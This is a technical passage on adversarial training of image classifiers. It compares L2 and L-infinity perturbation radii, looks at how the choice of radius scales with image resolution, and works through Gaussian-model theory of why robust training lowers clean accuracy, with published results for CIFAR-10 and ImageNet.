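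So neither of the two standard CIFAR-10 radii allows every change that the other does. The L2 radius allows larger changes to a few pixel values, and the L-infinity radius allows a larger overall change in L2 norm. *VanillaBench* describes the L2 setting as the weaker threat, which is true only in the sense that it lowers clean accuracy less. The average gap in clean accuracy between robust networks and standard ones of the same or a similar architecture was 3.50 points at the L2 radius and 7.59 at the L-infinity radius. This comparison is rough because the averages cover different sets of networks, 20 for L2 and 96 for L-infinity.

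The L2 ball of radius ε√d contains the L-infinity ball of radius ε, but it also contains many changes that the L-infinity ball excludes, so treating the two radii as equivalent overstates the match. For example, an L2 radius of 1.74 lets an attacker turn a black pixel white, because changing three colour values by 1 each gives an L2 distance of √3, or about 1.73. An L-infinity radius of 8/255 rules this out, because each colour value can change by at most eight grey levels. Training at 1.74 therefore requires robustness to more changes than training at 8/255, and probably lowers clean accuracy more.

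How much more depends on how evenly the network's sensitivity is spread over the image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive the effect of a small attack from the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Within an L-infinity radius ε, an attacker can raise the loss by about ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. Within an L2 radius r, the rise is about r‖g‖₂. The two attacks do equal damage when

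$$r = \varepsilon\,\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}$$

For an image with four pixel values and the gradient (4, 1, 1, 0), the absolute values of the gradient add up to 6, and its L2 norm is √18, about 4.24. If the L∞ radius ε is 1, the matching L2 radius is 6/4.24, about 1.41, while the corner of the L∞ ball is √4 = 2 from the center. An attacker with an L2 radius of 2 could raise the loss by 8.5 instead of 6 by putting most of the change into the first pixel value. The distance to the corner equals the matching L2 radius only if all the gradient entries have the same absolute value.

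### Radii with the same clean cost

Matching clean accuracy is a more useful way to convert between the norms. Salman and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 under both norms with the same schedule, so each L-infinity radius can be matched to the L2 radius that gives the same clean accuracy. At an L-infinity radius of 1/255, clean accuracy was 72.05%. Under the L2 norm, it was 73.16% at a radius of 0.5 and 70.43% at a radius of 1, so linear interpolation gives a matching L2 radius of about 0.70. That is 0.46 times the corner length for 1/255, which is 1.52.

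| L-infinity radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Corner length ε√d | L2 radius with equal clean accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 73.73 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 1/255 | 72.05 | 1.52 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 2/255 | 69.10 | 3.04 | 1.35 | 0.44 |
| 4/255 | 63.86 | 6.09 | 2.73 | 0.45 |
| 8/255 | 54.53 | 12.17 | 5.48 | 0.45 |

The ratio stays close to 0.45 as the radius grows sixteenfold. For 224-pixel images, this means an L2 radius of roughly 0.7 per grey level. The last row is an extrapolation because the largest L2 radius in the tables is 5, where the network still scored 56.13%.

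This calculation uses one architecture and one dataset, with one training run at each radius and linear interpolation between widely spaced points. The same calculation gives ratios of 0.49 to 0.55 for the ResNet-18 and 0.41 to 0.45 for the WideResNet-50-2. For the CIFAR-10 networks of Tsipras and colleagues, it gives 0.52 to 0.56 at 2, 4 and 8/255. Half the corner length is usually within about a fifth of the right L2 radius, which is close enough to judge whether two published drops in clean accuracy were measured at similar radii.

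By this calculation, the standard L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 is equivalent to about 4.4/255, a little over half the standard L-infinity radius. This is consistent with the smaller gap for L2 in *VanillaBench*.

In the gradient formula, a network that was equally sensitive to a fifth of the pixel values and ignored the rest would give a ratio of 0.45, since √0.2 is 0.45. Real gradients are not divided so neatly, and training against two attacks that raise the loss equally may affect clean accuracy differently. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a closer match to the corner when they trained small six-layer networks on CIFAR-10 under both norms. After they rescaled the radii by √d, the accuracy curves almost coincided. They proposed √d as an order-of-magnitude rule, though, so a ratio of 0.45 does not contradict it.

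Two networks trained at the same radius can have nearly the same clean accuracy but differ by about ten points in accuracy under attack in another norm. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained networks at an L-infinity radius of 4/255 and also attacked them at an L2 radius of 2. In a ConvNeXt-T, they used two ordinary convolution layers in place of the layer that cuts the image into patches. This raised accuracy under the L2 attack from 38.02% to 48.42%, while clean accuracy rose only from 72.40% to 72.72% and accuracy under the L-infinity attack from 48.60% to 49.46%.

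Kang and colleagues compared how well training with each norm protects against attacks. They trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes and paired L2 radii of 300 to 4,800, on the 0-to-255 scale, with L-infinity radii of 1 to 16. Each L2 radius was about 0.77 times the matching corner length. The L2 networks did slightly worse than the L-infinity networks against L-infinity attacks and better against every other type of attack tested. They chose the range of radii for each type of attack using a rough version of the equal-cost rule. Training at the smallest radius should leave accuracy close to that of standard training, and the largest should reduce accuracy substantially or alter images enough to confuse people. They also showed that trimming the ranges unevenly made some attacks look stronger than they were.

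### Enlarging an image

Suppose we enlarge an image and its perturbation r times per side by copying each pixel into an r×r block. The largest change to any pixel value stays the same, so the perturbation's L-infinity norm does not change. Its L2 norm grows by a factor of r, because each term now appears r² times in the sum of squares. Going from 32 to 224 pixels per side gives r = 7, so an L2 radius of 0.5 becomes 3.5, while an L-infinity radius of 8/255 stays at 8/255. By this conversion, the ImageNet L2 radius of 3 is slightly smaller than the CIFAR-10 L2 radius of 0.5.

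The larger image also gives an attacker new options, because pixels within a block can now change separately. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proved that these options need not help. A classifier can average each block back into one pixel and then apply the best small-image classifier. Averaging divides the L2 length of any change by at least r, so if the small-image classifier withstands changes of length ε, the combined one withstands changes of length rε. Averaging also cannot increase the largest change to a pixel value, so the combined classifier withstands the same L-infinity radius as the small-image one.

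Standard training does not find such a classifier. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits from 28 pixels per side to 56 and 112, and networks with standard training became easier to fool as the digits grew. After adversarial training, the L2 change needed to fool the network doubled each time the side length doubled, as the theorem predicts.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran the most direct test of clean accuracy by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 through pixel copying. They trained a separate network for each size and each L-infinity radius, keeping the number of weights the same. Under standard training, vulnerability grew roughly in proportion to the side length, and training at a larger radius flattened this growth. The curves of clean accuracy against training radius overlapped for all four sizes, so a given L-infinity radius lowered clean accuracy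 as much at 256 pixels as at 32. They worked mainly with radii well below one grey level, so applying the result to 8/255 is an extrapolation.

These experiments qualify Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that small changes add up because images have so many pixel values. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) tested this argument with a linear classifier that separated threes from sevens. Enlarging the digits from 28 to 200 pixels per side multiplied the number of pixel values by more than 50, but the adversarial changes were just as visible as before. Copying a pixel fifty times multiplies both the attacker's and the digit's contributions to the weighted sum by fifty.

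### Photographs at higher resolution

A photograph taken at higher resolution contains more detail than an enlarged one. Salman and colleagues separated the effect of detail from that of pixel count by resizing every image to ImageNet size. They started with ImageNet networks trained at various L2 radii and trained only a new final layer on each of twelve other datasets. The best radius was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets.

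They then shrank the images in all twelve datasets to 32×32 pixels and enlarged them again. The curves of accuracy against radius became almost the same as those for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The network received the same number of pixel values in both versions of the experiment, so the change likely came from the loss of fine detail. A large radius hides fine detail, as in their one-pixel example, and shrunken images contain less of it.

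Salman and colleagues did not regard this as conclusive. It also measures how useful a network's features are for a new dataset, not how much clean accuracy is lost by adversarial training on that dataset. But a comparison by Shafahi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and an MNIST digit enlarged to 56 pixels per side has 3,136, yet the CIFAR-10 classifier was far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The number of pixel values is a poor guide to how much clean accuracy will be lost at a given radius on a new dataset.

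Extra detail can also help a robust network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues built a twelve-class dataset of about 80,000 ImageNet photographs, 256 pixels on each side, and trained networks on the originals and on smaller copies. Adversarial training reached a much better balance between accuracy and vulnerability on the originals than on the smaller copies.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained separate networks on the same photographs at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. Their results show how far photographs depart from the pixel-copying rule. They measured each change by its mean squared error, which is the squared L2 length divided by the number of pixel values, d. The square root of this error is a typical change per pixel value, and multiplying it by √d gives the L2 length. The table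 converts their results for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on photographs of 30 kinds of food. It shows the size of change that was enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

| Pixels per side | Mean squared error | Typical change (grey levels) | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.000316 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 128 | 0.000149 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 256 | 0.0000865 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
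| 400 | 0.0000568 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

The L2 length rose to only 5.2. If photographs behaved like images enlarged by pixel copying, it would have risen to 12.3 and the typical change would have stayed at 4.5 grey levels. Keeping the L2 radius constant at a higher resolution therefore makes the attacker's task harder, while scaling it with the side length makes the task easier. The results do not show how much clean accuracy was lost at each resolution, because the training attack had no effective size limit and stopped as soon as the network made a mistake. All the ResNet-50s also started from ImageNet weights, which may suit some image sizes better than others.

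Singh and colleagues held the L-infinity radius fixed but varied only the test resolution. They argue that a fixed L-infinity radius becomes at least as powerful at higher resolution, because the attacker controls more pixel values. Their large ConvNeXt, trained at 224 pixels and 4/255, gave these accuracies (%):

| Test radius | 192 pixels | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
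| 4/255 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 8/255 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

Increasing the image size from 224 to 288 pixels raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points and accuracy at radius 4/255 by 1.1 points, but lowered accuracy at 8/255 by 0.6 points. The benefit of a larger image outweighed the attacker's extra freedom at 4/255 but not at 8/255. Networks trained at each resolution might behave differently.

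A reasonable starting point for larger images is the same L-infinity radius, or the old L2 radius multiplied by the ratio of the new side length to the old one. Both choices keep the permitted change per pixel value constant, but they don't predict how much clean accuracy will be lost on photographs. Measuring that loss requires training at the new resolution.

### What no norm captures

The L2 and L-infinity norms of a change δ depend only on the sizes of its entries, not on their signs or positions. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by eight grey levels gives an L-infinity norm of 8/255 and an L2 norm of 1.74. A pattern of plus and minus eight that traces the faint outline of another object has the same norms, although only the pattern adds a shape to the image.

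The norms also measure the size of a change regardless of the image it is applied to. In a foggy photograph whose pixel values all lie between 120 and 136, changing each pixel by up to eight grey levels can turn the whole image a uniform grey. Changes of the same size are hardly noticeable in a sharp black-and-white drawing. Texture matters too, since a faint speckle that stands out against a clear sky is invisible in gravel. Using one radius for a whole dataset therefore allows much more visible damage to some images than to others.

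Some changes that people hardly notice are enormous under either norm. If an image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every value by the full range. At CIFAR-10 size, that is an L-infinity change of 255/255 and an L2 length of 55.4, more than thirty times the corner length for 8/255. Kang and colleagues point out that networks trained against L-infinity attacks remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts. They also trained networks against elastic deformations, which move pixels instead of altering their values. Training at larger deformation sizes improved accuracy against deformations but reduced it against all the other attacks, so deformation size is not just another measure of the same radius.

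The effect of a perturbation also depends on where it falls in the image. A change of eight grey levels to a bird's beak may remove something the classifier needs, while the same change to the background may not. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used salience maps, which mark the important parts of an image, to guide adversarial training. Clean accuracy was higher than with other adversarial training methods on every dataset and architecture tested. The gains in robust accuracy shrank as the attacks grew stronger, and computer-generated maps gave higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy than human-made ones. Part of the clean gain may therefore come from weaker protection, but the results fit the idea that the clean accuracy lost at a given radius depends on which pixels the training attack changes.

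Simon-Gabriel and colleagues called finding a norm that matches human perception "a project in its own right". Scaling the L2 radius with √d keeps the ratio between the L2 norms of the image and the perturbation constant, which they suggested could correspond to a constant threshold of visibility. This can hold only on average, because the ratio is the same whether the change is spread thinly over the background or concentrated on the object. People have to look at the altered images to judge whether a particular radius leaves the label intact.

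## Why accuracy falls as the radius grows

The measured curves show how much clean accuracy falls at each radius. The reason it falls is easier to see in a problem small enough to solve exactly than in a network with millions of weights.

### Two Gaussian classes

In a simple example, each input consists of d numbers, called features, and belongs to one of two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Feature i has an average of μᵢ in the first class and −μᵢ in the second. Within each class, the features vary independently, each following a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation 1. A feature with a large average separates the classes well on its own, while features with small averages help only when many are combined.

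A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and answers +1 if the sum is positive. Multiplying this sum by y gives a score that is positive whenever the answer is correct. The score has mean w·μ, the sum of all the products wᵢμᵢ, and standard deviation ‖w‖₂, so clean accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\|w\|_2}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

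An attacker with an L-infinity radius ε does the most damage by moving every feature by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Robust accuracy is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}\right)$$

To find the weights that maximise it, first give each weight the same sign as its μᵢ, since the opposite sign would only lower w·μ. The numerator then becomes the sum of |wᵢ|(|μᵢ| − ε). A feature whose |μᵢ| is smaller than ε makes a negative contribution, so its best weight is zero. For the remaining features, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the ratio is largest when the weights are proportional to |μᵢ| − ε. The solution is

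$$w_i=\mathrm{sign}(\mu_i)\,\max(|\mu_i|-\varepsilon,\,0)$$

Each weight shrinks in magnitude to |μᵢ| − ε, and features with |μᵢ| < ε get zero weight. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves this rule for linear classifiers, including when one class is more common than the other. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) proves that no nonlinear classifier has higher robust accuracy in this problem.

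### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

Let one feature have mean 1 and a hundred others have mean 0.1. At a radius of 0.05 the best weights are 0.95 for the strong feature and 0.05 for each weak one. Then w·μ is 0.95 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.45, and ‖w‖₂ is √(0.9025 + 0.25) = 1.074. Their ratio is 1.351, which gives a clean accuracy of 91.2%. The same calculation at other radii gives:

| Radius | Strong weight | Each weak weight | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at this radius (%) | Same, for the standard classifier (%) |
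|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 92.0 | 89.7 | 89.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 91.2 | 85.8 | 84.7 |
| 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 88.3 | 82.7 | 78.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 84.1 | 81.6 | 73.8 |

As the radius grows from 0.1 to 1, clean accuracy stays at 84.1% because the classifier uses only the strong feature, and shrinking that feature's weight never changes the sign of the sum. Robust accuracy keeps falling, and at a radius of 1 the classifier can do no better than guessing.

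Increasing the radius slightly from zero barely lowers clean accuracy, because the standard classifier already maximizes it. Clean accuracy depends only on the angle between the weights and μ, which is zero at radius zero. A small radius ε turns the weights by an angle θ roughly proportional to ε. The cosine of a small angle is about 1 − θ²/2, so the drop in accuracy grows roughly as ε². In the example, a radius of 0.01 lowers clean accuracy by 0.024 points and a radius of 0.02 lowers it by 0.106, a little over four times as much.

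Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues proved that this holds generally for two equally common Gaussian classes, even when the features are correlated. When the radius is small enough, clean accuracy falls by at most a constant times ε². At a radius of 0.02, their bounds imply a drop of between 0.06 and 0.7 points in the example. They infer that nearly accurate robust classifiers are possible in theory at small radii, although practical training rarely finds them.

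Later increases in the radius reduce clean accuracy more because the weak features together carry half of the information. Their squared means add up to 1, the same as the strong feature's. Raising the radius from 0 to 0.02 removes a fifth of each weak weight, while raising it from 0.08 to 0.10 removes all that is left. Clean accuracy falls by 0.05 points per 0.01 of radius in the first interval and by 2.1 points in the last.

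This drop in accuracy occurs only because the features differ in strength. Two hundred features, each with mean 0.1, would also give a standard classifier 92.1% accuracy. Any radius below 0.1 would shrink all their weights equally, which would leave every answer unchanged. Clean accuracy would therefore stay at 92.1% until the radius reached 0.1, when all the features would become useless at once. For features that vary independently, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues showed that the drop is zero only if all the non-zero means have the same size and the radius does not exceed it. They call such symmetry "unimaginable" in practice.

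### The L2 norm

An attacker with an L2 radius lowers the score most by moving the input straight against the weights, which subtracts ε‖w‖₂. Robust accuracy becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\|w\|_2}-\varepsilon\right)$$

The attack now subtracts the same amount whatever the weights are, so the weights with the best clean accuracy also have the best robust accuracy. In the example, training at any L2 radius below √2, the length of μ, leaves clean accuracy at 92.1%. Dobriban and colleagues proved that no other kind of classifier does better. The result requires two equally common classes with equal noise in every feature. If any of these conditions is relaxed, adversarial training can lower clean accuracy again.

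Suppose first that the +1 class makes up a share π of the data. The best robust classifier still uses μ as its weights, but it answers +1 only when x·μ exceeds

$$\frac{\ln\big((1-\pi)/\pi\big)}{2\,(1-\varepsilon/\|\mu\|_2)}$$

A larger radius pushes this threshold further towards the rare class. Dobriban and colleagues plot a case where the rare class makes up a fifth of the data, μ has length 1 and the radius is 0.5. By their formula, the threshold doubles from 0.69 at radius zero to 1.39, which lowers overall clean accuracy from 88.8% to 86.3%. Accuracy on the rare class falls from 62% to 35%, while accuracy on the common class rises from 95% to 99%. Checking clean accuracy for each class separately is therefore important when training a robust classifier on imbalanced data.

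With three classes, increasing the radius can also lower clean accuracy, even if the classes are equally common. Suppose a single feature has mean −1, 0 or 1, depending on the class. According to Dobriban and colleagues' formulas, the boundaries stay at −0.5 and 0.5 until the radius reaches about 0.09. Beyond that, the best classifier that divides the line into at most three intervals never chooses the middle class, and clean accuracy drops abruptly from 58.9% to 56.1%. The classifier drops the middle class because inputs within ε of a boundary are vulnerable, and including that class requires two boundaries instead of one.

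Unequal noise probably matters more for photographs. If one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, they are equally informative. The best standard classifier gives them weights of 1 and 10, for a clean accuracy of 92.1%, but the large second weight lets a small change in that feature shift the output a lot. At an L2 radius of 0.1, the best robust weights are about 0.95 and 1.52, and clean accuracy falls to 87.4%. Fine detail in an image can resemble the second feature because it is faint but consistent. Salman and colleagues' example of two classes that differ in one pixel is the extreme case, with no noise.

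### Features that an attacker can reverse

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras and colleagues used a similar model to prove that the conflict does not depend on the classifier or the training method. Their strong feature equals the label with probability p, say 95%, and its opposite otherwise. Each of the d weak features has mean η in the +1 class and −η in the −1 class, with standard deviation 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, averaging them gives the correct label 99.9% of the time.

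An attacker with an L-infinity radius of 2η can subtract 2η from every weak feature of a +1 input, which shifts their means from η to −η, the same as in the other class. On clean inputs, the weak average disagrees with the strong feature about 5% of the time and is nearly always right when it does. The attack raises the disagreement rate to 95% and makes the weak average nearly always wrong.

A classifier that reaches 99% clean accuracy has to side with the weak features in four fifths of the disagreements, since the strong feature alone gives only 95%. Under attack the same habit leaves it correct on a fifth of 95% of the inputs, or 19%. In general, if the clean error is δ, robust accuracy is at most

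$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack. Choosing this classifier lowers clean accuracy by almost five points, even though the attacker moves each feature by only 0.06.

In the Gaussian example, the attack erases the information in the weak features once the radius reaches their mean, η, so a robust classifier stops using them at half the distance that this theorem requires. At a radius of 2η, the attack reverses the features' correlation with the label.

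Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real images by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training gave weight to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on the radius. They then used standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. As they added more weakly correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell, as the shrink-and-drop rule predicts.

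### How much of the cost comes from limited data

The formulas so far use the true means, so more training data would not remove the drops in clean accuracy they predict. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues confirmed this for classifiers trained on samples, using a simplified loss equal to minus the score and a cap on the size of each weight. With enough data, the drop almost certainly disappears if every mean is at least as large as the radius, but almost certainly remains if some feature has a non-zero mean smaller than the radius.

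In other cases, clean accuracy falls only because training data are limited. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) constructs a problem where unlimited data would yield a classifier that is both accurate and robust, but adversarial training on a limited sample lowers clean accuracy. Robust self-training removes this drop by using a standard classifier to label extra unlabelled inputs and including them in adversarial training. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that with few examples, fitting perturbed inputs can raise the clean error even if no label is noisy.

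Raghunathan and colleagues also report that their standard and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks both reached 100% training accuracy. The adversarially trained network was therefore large enough to fit its training set, and its extra mistakes appeared only on new images. This fits a shortage of training data, but it doesn't rule out that the network stopped using features that would help with new images, because it could still reach 100% by memorising the 50,000 training images.

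Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, solved a case where a shortage of data causes the entire loss of accuracy. One feature is exactly +r/2 or −r/2, depending on the class, and all the others are pure noise. The attack can change only the informative feature, and by less than r/2, so a classifier that uses this feature alone is always right. But there are fewer training examples than features, so training can also separate the classes in the training set using accidental patterns in the noise.

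Suppose r is 12 and the training radius is 4.5. The attack shrinks the informative feature in the training set from ±6 to ±1.5, so the accidental patterns look four times as useful by comparison. With 10,000 features and 50 examples, the formula gives a clean error of about 0.5% after standard training and 26% after adversarial training. The error after adversarial training falls to about 2% with 500 examples and is close to zero with 5,000.

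They saw similar behaviour with images when they pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto random backgrounds and let the attack brighten or darken only the bird. With 20 training images, a larger radius raised the clean error so much that accuracy under attack fell as well. With 200 or more, adversarial training improved accuracy under attack. The result doesn't directly apply to the usual CIFAR-10 training, because these attacks target the object itself and an L-infinity attack need not.

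Adversarial training against an L-infinity attack can raise clean accuracy when data are scarce. Dobriban and colleagues studied linear classifiers with the simplified loss and a limit on ‖w‖₂. They showed that adversarial training shrinks each feature's sample mean toward zero by the radius, and gives zero weight to any feature whose sample mean is smaller than the radius in absolute value. With 25 examples and noise of variance 1, the sample mean of a useless feature has a standard deviation of 0.2, so a radius of 0.2 removes about two thirds of the useless features. Standard training would give them all some weight. This probably explains why Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy on small subsets of MNIST. The gain became a loss as the training set grew. On CIFAR-10, the gain on small subsets was weaker.

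More data can also increase the clean error of a robust classifier. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied the Gaussian problem with the simplified loss and capped weights, and distinguished three strengths of adversary:

- **Weak:** the radius is well below every feature's mean, and more data always lowers the clean test loss.
- **Medium:** the radius is just below the means, and the loss falls, rises for a while and falls again.
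- **Strong:** the radius is at least as large as every mean, and beyond some number of examples more data always raises the loss.

Under a strong adversary, clean accuracy falls because the classifier drops weak features. Consider a feature with mean 0.1 and a training radius of 0.2. With 25 examples, the feature's sample mean exceeds 0.2 by chance 31% of the time, and the classifier uses it. With 400 examples, this happens only 2% of the time. More data makes it clearer that the feature's mean is below the radius, so the loss of clean accuracy is largest with unlimited data. Under a weak adversary, the loss disappears with unlimited data because every feature is strong enough to keep.

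The proof of the medium case is flawed because its formula gives a feature a negative weight when the feature's sample mean is positive but smaller than the radius. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues' solution of the same problem shows that a weight of zero gives a lower adversarial loss. With this correction, the test loss falls steadily as training data is added whenever the radius is below every mean, so the temporary rise disappears. The weak and strong cases still hold. Min and colleagues also saw a temporary rise in simulations that counted wrong answers instead of using this loss, at radii between 0.7 and 1.0 times the mean. The medium case may therefore occur with other losses, though the rise would still end with enough data.

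### Comparison with the CIFAR-10 curve

In the CIFAR-10 networks of Tsipras and colleagues, clean accuracy fell by 2.6, 5.7 and 12.6 points at L-infinity radii of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Each doubling of the radius multiplied the drop by only about 2.2, whereas a drop that grew with ε² would have quadrupled. In Hou and Liu's ResNet-18, raising the radius from 0 to 1/255 lowered clean accuracy as much as raising it from 1/255 to 2/255. Neither result shows the near-zero initial drop of the Gaussian example.

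The example starts flat because none of its features is weaker than 0.1. Replace the hundred weak features with four groups: 1,600 features with mean 0.0125, 400 with mean 0.025, 100 with mean 0.05 and 25 with mean 0.1. The squared means still add up to 1, and standard accuracy is still 92.1%. At radii of 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, clean accuracy is now 90.3%, 88.5%, 86.3% and 84.1%. Counting 0.0125 as one unit of radius allows a comparison with grey levels:

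| Points lost per unit of radius | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model, four groups of weak features | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

In the model, the loss of clean accuracy still grows with ε² at first, but only at radii too small to appear in the table. So the measured curve is compatible with the shrink-and-drop rule if photographs contain many useful features weaker than one grey level. This is weak evidence for the rule, though, because it can produce curves of many shapes depending on the feature strengths chosen. Predicting the accuracy loss on a new dataset would require knowing those strengths in advance, and nobody has a list of the features in a photograph.

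The L2 results are harder to reconcile with the simplest model. It predicts no loss of accuracy, but Tsipras and colleagues' L2 networks lost up to 16.5 points. Class imbalance can't explain the loss, because CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class. Unequal noise, the larger number of classes and limited data remain possible causes.

In the Gaussian model, the drop in accuracy depends only on the data, but on CIFAR-10 it also depends on the network. At the smallest radius, Hou and Liu's larger network lost less accuracy than their ResNet-18 on the same images. A larger network may find robust substitutes for some of the features it has to give up, because networks learn their features from the pixels, while a linear classifier can only reweight the features it receives. The Gaussian model also assumes that training finds the best robust classifier and that no permitted perturbation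 changes the true label.

Gaussian classes always overlap, so some inputs lie close to the boundary wherever the classifier puts it, but real classes may not overlap. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues cite evidence that the classes in standard image benchmarks lie far enough apart for one classifier to be as accurate as possible both on clean images and under attack. If so, the drop in clean accuracy measured on those benchmarks is not inherent in the data and would come from the network, the training method or the limited number of images.

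## Training at very small radii

In the Gaussian model, the drop in clean accuracy shrinks with the square of the radius, so a small enough radius should barely reduce accuracy. The ImageNet networks of Salman and colleagues fit this prediction at L2 radii up to about 0.05. Other studies report that mild adversarial training raises accuracy, either on clean images or on data that differ from the training set.

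### ImageNet at L2 radii up to 0.1

The ResNet-50's clean accuracy was 75.80% after standard training and 75.59% after adversarial training at a radius of 0.05. The WideResNet-50-2's clean accuracy rose from 76.97% with standard training to 77.26% with adversarial training at a radius of 0.03. The table shows the change in clean accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the standard-trained network of the same architecture.

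| Network | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | +0.11 | −0.55 | −0.64 | −1.02 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.21 | −1.02 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | +0.28 | +0.29 | +0.20 | −0.23 |
| WideResNet-50-4 | +0.11 | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.27 |
| Average | +0.10 | −0.09 | −0.20 | −0.64 |

Each entry compares only two training runs, so the gains may be noise. Repeated CIFAR-10 runs had a standard deviation of 0.08 points. If ImageNet runs vary by about 0.1 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.14 points, and a gain of 0.29 points is about twice that. Chance alone would then produce at least one gain this large among the twelve comparisons at the three smallest radii roughly one time in five.

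The three gains of the WideResNet-50-2 are not independent evidence, because all are measured against the same standard network. If that network scored low by chance, all three comparisons would show gains. Averaged over the four architectures, clean accuracy shows no measurable drop up to a radius of 0.03 and a small one at 0.05, mostly from the ResNet-18.

### What a radius of 0.05 allows

An attacker who spreads an L2 change of 0.05 evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 image moves each value by about 0.03 of a grey level. An attacker who puts the whole change into one value can move it by 0.05 × 255, or about 13 grey levels. An 8-bit file stores only whole grey levels, so an attacker who has to save the image could change at most 162 values by one level each, about a thousandth of the total.

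Training at an L2 radius of 0.05 gives very little protection. Even a network that withstood every change of that length would be guaranteed to withstand L-infinity changes of only 0.03 grey levels. An L-infinity attack of one grey level can reach an L2 length of 1.52, thirty times the training radius.

At the rate found earlier of 0.7 L2 units per grey level, which matches clean accuracy rather than guarantees, an L2 radius of 0.05 is equivalent to about 0.07 grey levels. The smallest L-infinity radius that Salman and colleagues tried was half a grey level, which lowered the ResNet-50's clean accuracy by two points. For that network on ImageNet, the range of L-infinity radii with almost no loss of clean accuracy therefore ends somewhere below half a grey level.

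Theory also suggests that such networks remain close to standard ones. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) analyses a two-layer vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. It derives three ranges of perturbation size, and in the lowest, training proceeds much as it does on clean images.

### Transfer to other datasets

An ImageNet network trained at a small radius can be a better starting point for another task, even when it is slightly worse at ImageNet. Salman and colleagues tested this on twelve other datasets, retraining only the final layer. They chose the radius with one set of random seeds and measured accuracy over ten trials with another set. The robust networks scored higher on all twelve datasets, by 5.2 points on average. Gains of 14.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 21.1 points on CIFAR-100 account for more than half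 of that average. On textures, flowers and pets, the gain was less than a quarter of a point.

The results for the ResNet-50 show how much of this a very small radius provides (accuracy in %):

| Dataset | Standard | 0.05 | 0.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet itself | 75.80 | 75.59 | 73.16 | 62.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61 | 83.78 | 91.10 | 94.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94 | 63.13 | 74.18 | 79.43 |
| Aircraft | 37.27 | 39.71 | 41.64 | 39.32 |
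| Cars | 44.52 | 46.74 | 47.28 | 40.34 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.21 | 82.51 | 81.21 | 75.42 |
| Textures | 68.14 | 68.16 | 65.21 | 59.59 |

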